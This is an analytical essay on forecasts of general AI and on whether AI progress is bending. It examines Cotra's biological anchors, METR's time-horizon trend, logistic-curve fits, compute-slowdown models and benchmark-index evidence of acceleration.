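Any single headline date is rather arbitrary. When Adamczewski combined the answers on tasks and occupations and took medians instead of averages, he got 2073 instead of 2047, though he is not confident that medians are better. He also searched for articles that cited either the task result or the occupation result. He found seven, and six of them gave only the task result, which is the earlier date.

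### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of general AI centred on the 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when developers would be able to afford it. She based the first estimate on reference points she called "anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in the whole of animal evolution. The term is unrelated to anchoring bias.

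For the second quantity, she needed the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with later estimates from Epoch AI. The table's forecast for computation follows from the other two.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Later estimate |
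|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Spending and the price of computation were close to the forecasts. Cotra left out the growing length of training runs, but about three quarters of the total error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Small differences in the yearly growth rate matter greatly because the gap was around twelve orders of magnitude. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year.

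Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 per cent a year. She lowered this to roughly 30 per cent because researchers could work directly on that narrow task, whereas general AI might require progress on several problems at once. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains are not yet used up.

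Cotra called the published rates "anchoring points", but she would have been more accurate if she had kept the starting figure, so her mistake was not the one that anchoring predicts. Her adjustment accounts for about 30 per cent of the error on algorithms. The rest came from relying on a task where progress was unusually slow. That is closer to Ascher's assumption drag, although in 2020 there was little evidence against the assumption. She also said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

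Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those typically forecast today. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised it for treating algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as single numbers instead of ranges. With a range for algorithmic progress, readers could have seen how much the date depended on an input that Cotra considered weak.

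Cotra had moved her own date to about 2040 by 2022. Davidson's version gave 2043, and John Crox got 2030 when he reran it with Epoch AI's numbers. Astral Codex Ten counts the original forecast as wrong and the corrected one as impressively close to current expectations. I think it is too early to call the original wrong, because general AI has not arrived, although we know that important inputs were too low. I also think the corrected forecast's closeness to current expectations proves little, because those expectations are themselves forecasts.

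### While the dates remain open

If general AI arrives in 2030, the older forecasts would look far too late and the revisions towards earlier dates would look like slow learning, whereas an arrival in 2060 would mean that the researchers surveyed in 2016 were almost exactly right and most of the later revisions were mistakes. Agreement among forecasters adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all follow the same news. Economists, for example, broadly agreed that the US would have a recession in 2023, and it did not.

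Accuracy on nearer questions doesn't yet show whose dates for general AI are best. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected general AI early were no better than the rest at forecasting AI progress in 2025. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much AI systems with those scores will change the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes that disagreement as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is decades away.

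Even after general AI arrives, it may be unclear which forecasts of its date were right, because definitions differ. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3 per cent said that general AI already existed. The poll defined it as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much less demanding than outperforming every worker at every task.

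## Claims that AI progress has already bent

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of general AI, but a claim that progress has already begun to slow can be tested within months by checking whether new models fall below the old trend. The most explicit recent claim of this kind was about METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate.

### METR's trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated time horizons in two steps. They first gave each model a set of software tasks that skilled people had also attempted, and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

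chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = a + b · (release date)

A straight line on this logarithmic scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by the slope, b. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, and the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithms.

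METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) later replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of 33 models. The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. GPT-5's estimate, for example, rose from 137 minutes to 214.

### A logistic curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in the time horizon might already be slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to the original-suite horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR had also fitted an S-shaped curve, but reported an inflection far in the future.

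The preprint also fitted more complex models, described below, and compared how closely each curve matched METR's horizons. The errors it reports must be in squared minutes, because if they were in minutes, a typical miss would be five hours, which is longer than any horizon in the data.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
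| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two logistics | Successes on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | Successes on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | Successes on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Measuring errors in minutes favours the single logistic, which seems to win the comparison easily. A 10 per cent miss on a 137-minute horizon adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10 per cent miss on a one-minute horizon adds only 0.01. A curve fitted to minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models. METR's line is fitted in logarithms, where the two misses count equally, so it also has to fit the models of 2019 to 2023. Scoring it in minutes counts errors it was not fitted to minimise. A 71-minute miss on one recent model would be enough to produce the line's whole error of 340.

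The same difference helps explain why the two groups disagreed about the inflection point. The horizons, measured in minutes, rose along a roughly straight line from late 2024 to late 2025, as the middle of a logistic curve does. Their logarithms showed no clear slowdown for a curve to match.

A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so a logistic will fit the same data about as well as an exponential or better, if researchers use the same measure of error for both. A logistic's lower error on that data is therefore weak evidence of a bend.

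Another result in the table suggests that the fitting method matters more than the curve's shape. The model with two exponentials becomes METR's curve when the second exponential contributes nothing, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted it to individual task results instead of horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that all their tests use the same data as the fits.

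### What later models did to the ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. In *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter tdo (2025) lists METR's estimates for the models released on either side of 6 June 2025 as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve was typically off by about five minutes, so its value at the inflection point was probably close to 100 minutes. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

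| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | Suite | Multiple of the 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Original | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 4.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Extended in November 2026 | about 12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest comparison because METR measured it on the original suite, though it was not among the 15 models. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast with a METR researcher, gave the model's horizon on 3 January, so the implied ceiling was already too low a month before the preprint appeared.

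The other comparisons should allow for the change of task suite. If the new tasks raised every horizon as much as they raised GPT-5's, the ceiling would be about five hours instead of three. METR also warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gave reasons to doubt the figures below 16 hours. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. Correcting errors in the human task times might lower the longest horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60 per cent.

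Both reductions together lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about five hours, roughly equal to the adjusted ceiling, so that model's result alone might not have settled whether the ceiling held. Given the later models' results, the three-hour ceiling is untenable and a five-hour one is very hard to defend.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued on work that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's figures of a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. These second-hand figures are plausible, since growth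 from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would be a doubling about every four months.

The November update also tested AI models on work that requires judgement, where they did much worse. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a limit on what the models can do, but showing a bend would require comparable results from earlier models.

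### Base models, reasoning and the supposed wall

Ge and colleagues' second model treats recent progress as the product of two technologies. One is the *base model*, which learns mainly from large amounts of text, and the other is training the model to reason at length before answering. For a reasoning model,

time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning parts each follow a separate logistic curve against release date. In the fit, the base curve's inflection falls on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026.

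Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of logistic curves can look exponential for a long time before it flattens. Suppose each technology adds one unit to the growth rate until its inflection and almost nothing afterwards. With three technologies, the total grows at a rate of 3, then 2, then 1, and then levels off. The levelling-off is built in because the proof assumes a fixed number of technologies. They acknowledge that progress in their model will plateau unless there are new breakthroughs, and that we cannot tell from the data whether to expect any.

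The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, it would be about 6.7 hours on that date, or 10.5 hours starting from the revised figure of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by February. METR's older trend was also too low, but closer than a forecast of an imminent plateau.

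The base curve's inflection coincides with a burst of claims that AI had hit a *scaling wall*. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from text, had levelled off.

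A month later OpenAI announced o3, the reasoning model that sharply raised the best reported scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Anyone who had concluded that AI progress as a whole was stalling was wrong. The narrower claim about pre-training may have been right, and Ge and colleagues' fit is consistent with it. But nearly all the models in their data after October 2024 are reasoning models, so the fit is based on little direct evidence of how base models were developing.

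Something similar happened with chips after 2004, when clock speeds stalled but manufacturers used extra transistors to build more cores. In both cases, people close to the technology correctly identified a limit on one way of making progress. To forecast overall progress, they also had to know whether another way would replace it.

### Evidence of bends in the other direction

Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up around April 2024, several months before the claims that it had hit a wall. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, reported that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. This was about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Epoch dated the change by fitting two connected straight lines to the data and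 choosing the break that gave the best fit.

This method needs several models on each side of the break, so it can't detect a bend as it happens. In October 2024 the faster line would have been only about 3.5 points above the old one. The date of the break is also approximate, and Epoch's more recent estimate of 14 points a year starts from September 2024 instead of April.

The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. In Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a rise of about five points in the index corresponds to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. At 8 points a year the horizon would double about every seven and a half months, and at 15 points every four months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time at 50 per cent success had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in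 2025. If progress were following a logistic curve, the doubling time should have lengthened.

A more recent claim is that progress sped up again in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from using AI in research.

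The public can't check much of this. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change.

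Other companies' figures show a smaller change, if any. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is slightly above Epoch's 14 points a year and well short of double that rate. The evidence for an upward bend in 2024 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for another one across the industry in 2025, though neither measure shows a slowdown.

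### Does the chart measure what it seems to?

A bend in the time horizon could come from the tasks instead of the AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI.

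If a model's ability rises by one unit a year and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, its time horizon doubles in a year. If each doubling adds only a quarter of a unit, the same progress doubles the horizon four times, to 16 times its original length. A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Their method was also better than METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 period, and the estimates for the strongest models barely changed.

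Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of the models' ability on a suitable scale, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability on the suite more closely than it tracks task length. Their warning matters more for the future, because tasks longer than about 30 hours could again be unusually easy or hard for their length, which would bend the chart even if ability rose steadily.

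Errors in the human times are less of a problem for detecting a bend. METR usually had about four human attempts at each task, and for 29 per cent of tasks it relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to the analysis. Errors as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. But an error that grew with task length would change the slope. This could have happened if METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

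In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of human testers is small and unrepresentative. A computer can score every task, few tasks punish mistakes, and none involve working with other AI agents. These are good reasons not to assume that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can replace a person for 12 hours, but they cast less doubt on the trend, unless AI has improved much more slowly on realistic work.

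Lewis's (2026) more basic objection, in *General capability*, is that we can't say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and no such scale exists for AI capability. In Ge and colleagues' result, for example, the same horizons seem to level off when plotted in minutes but not when plotted on a logarithmic scale. We can still score a forecast of a specific measure, such as METR's time horizon, but the score doesn't settle whether AI in general has reached a turning point.

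### Slower growth in computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect a bend at a particular time. The time horizon has grown exponentially, but so has the computation AI companies use, and they may not be able to keep increasing it at the same rate.

In their model the time horizon depends on A · C, where C is the computation used in training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to

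dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the computation used for experiments, λ measures how much it helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of E. If the horizon is proportional to a power γ of A · C, and both kinds of computation grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of computation

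So if computation grows half as fast, the time horizon does too, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. The delay is longest for distant milestones. GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes, and reaching a month of work (about 167 hours) would take a little over six more doublings. At seven months each, that would happen in early 2029. Whitfill and colleagues get 2033 when they use OpenAI's own projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. At 80 per cent success, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years.

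They tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay nearly the same while the amount of computation varies. The time horizon rose with computation roughly as their model requires, with some flattening among the largest language models. They call this evidence limited, and it can't confirm their assumption about how algorithms improve. Two quantities that both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 would also look proportional if something else drove both.

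The model assumes that computation, not human or AI labour, limits research. METR's study of Anthropic challenges this assumption, because METR was confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues recognise that the model no longer applies if AI systems now do enough research to speed up progress. The model may still be useful if Imas and Garicano are right that spending explains much of the change.

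### Real work inside AI companies

Naam argues that the METR trend is misleading about practical progress. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extending the METR trend gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

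Part of the 33-fold gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might work up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Even a constant 33-fold gap would only delay progress by about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing.

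OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures for a rough check. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The difference between the two groups shows how fast success falls when tasks get twice as long. Extending that relationship in log-odds gives these horizons:

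| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50 per cent success, progress on OpenAI's real tasks was only a little slower than METR's recent trend, but at 80 per cent it was much slower. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80 per cent figures lie far outside their range, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact pace. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the agents different work as the agents improved, and if that work was harder, these figures would understate the progress.

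Naam's evidence therefore supports distinguishing occasional success from dependable success. It does not show that progress has bent, because we can't tell from seven months of one company's data whether reliability was ever improving faster.

### Does an eventual limit help with the date?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI progress must flatten eventually but argues that this is almost no help in predicting when. He puts Ge and colleagues' paper first in a "hall of fame" of mistaken S-curves, ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections, because the next model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

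The preprint arguably makes no firm prediction. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and says its goal is to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of its own. But it also concludes that the increase "is not exponential". The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps the disclaimer but has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Readers could reasonably take this wording as a claim about AI progress itself, and later results on METR's measure count against that claim.

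Alexander asks anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level either to explain what will slow it down or to accept the rule that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. His example of a good explanation concerns the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have estimated the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have seen that nobody would pay to develop the next one.

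His hall of fame contains only bends that people forecast too early. People have also extended trends too far, as the chip industry did in its forecasts of clock speed. Mistaken S-curves are therefore no evidence that a particular exponential will continue.

The best reply to Alexander is to explain what will slow progress down, as Whitfill and colleagues did before he wrote. They expect progress to slow when growth in computing power slows, and they use a company's spending plans to estimate when that will happen. Their forecast could be wrong if AI systems take over more of the research or companies spend more than they planned. If growth in computing power slows around 2028 and the time horizon keeps doubling at its old pace, their explanation will be wrong.
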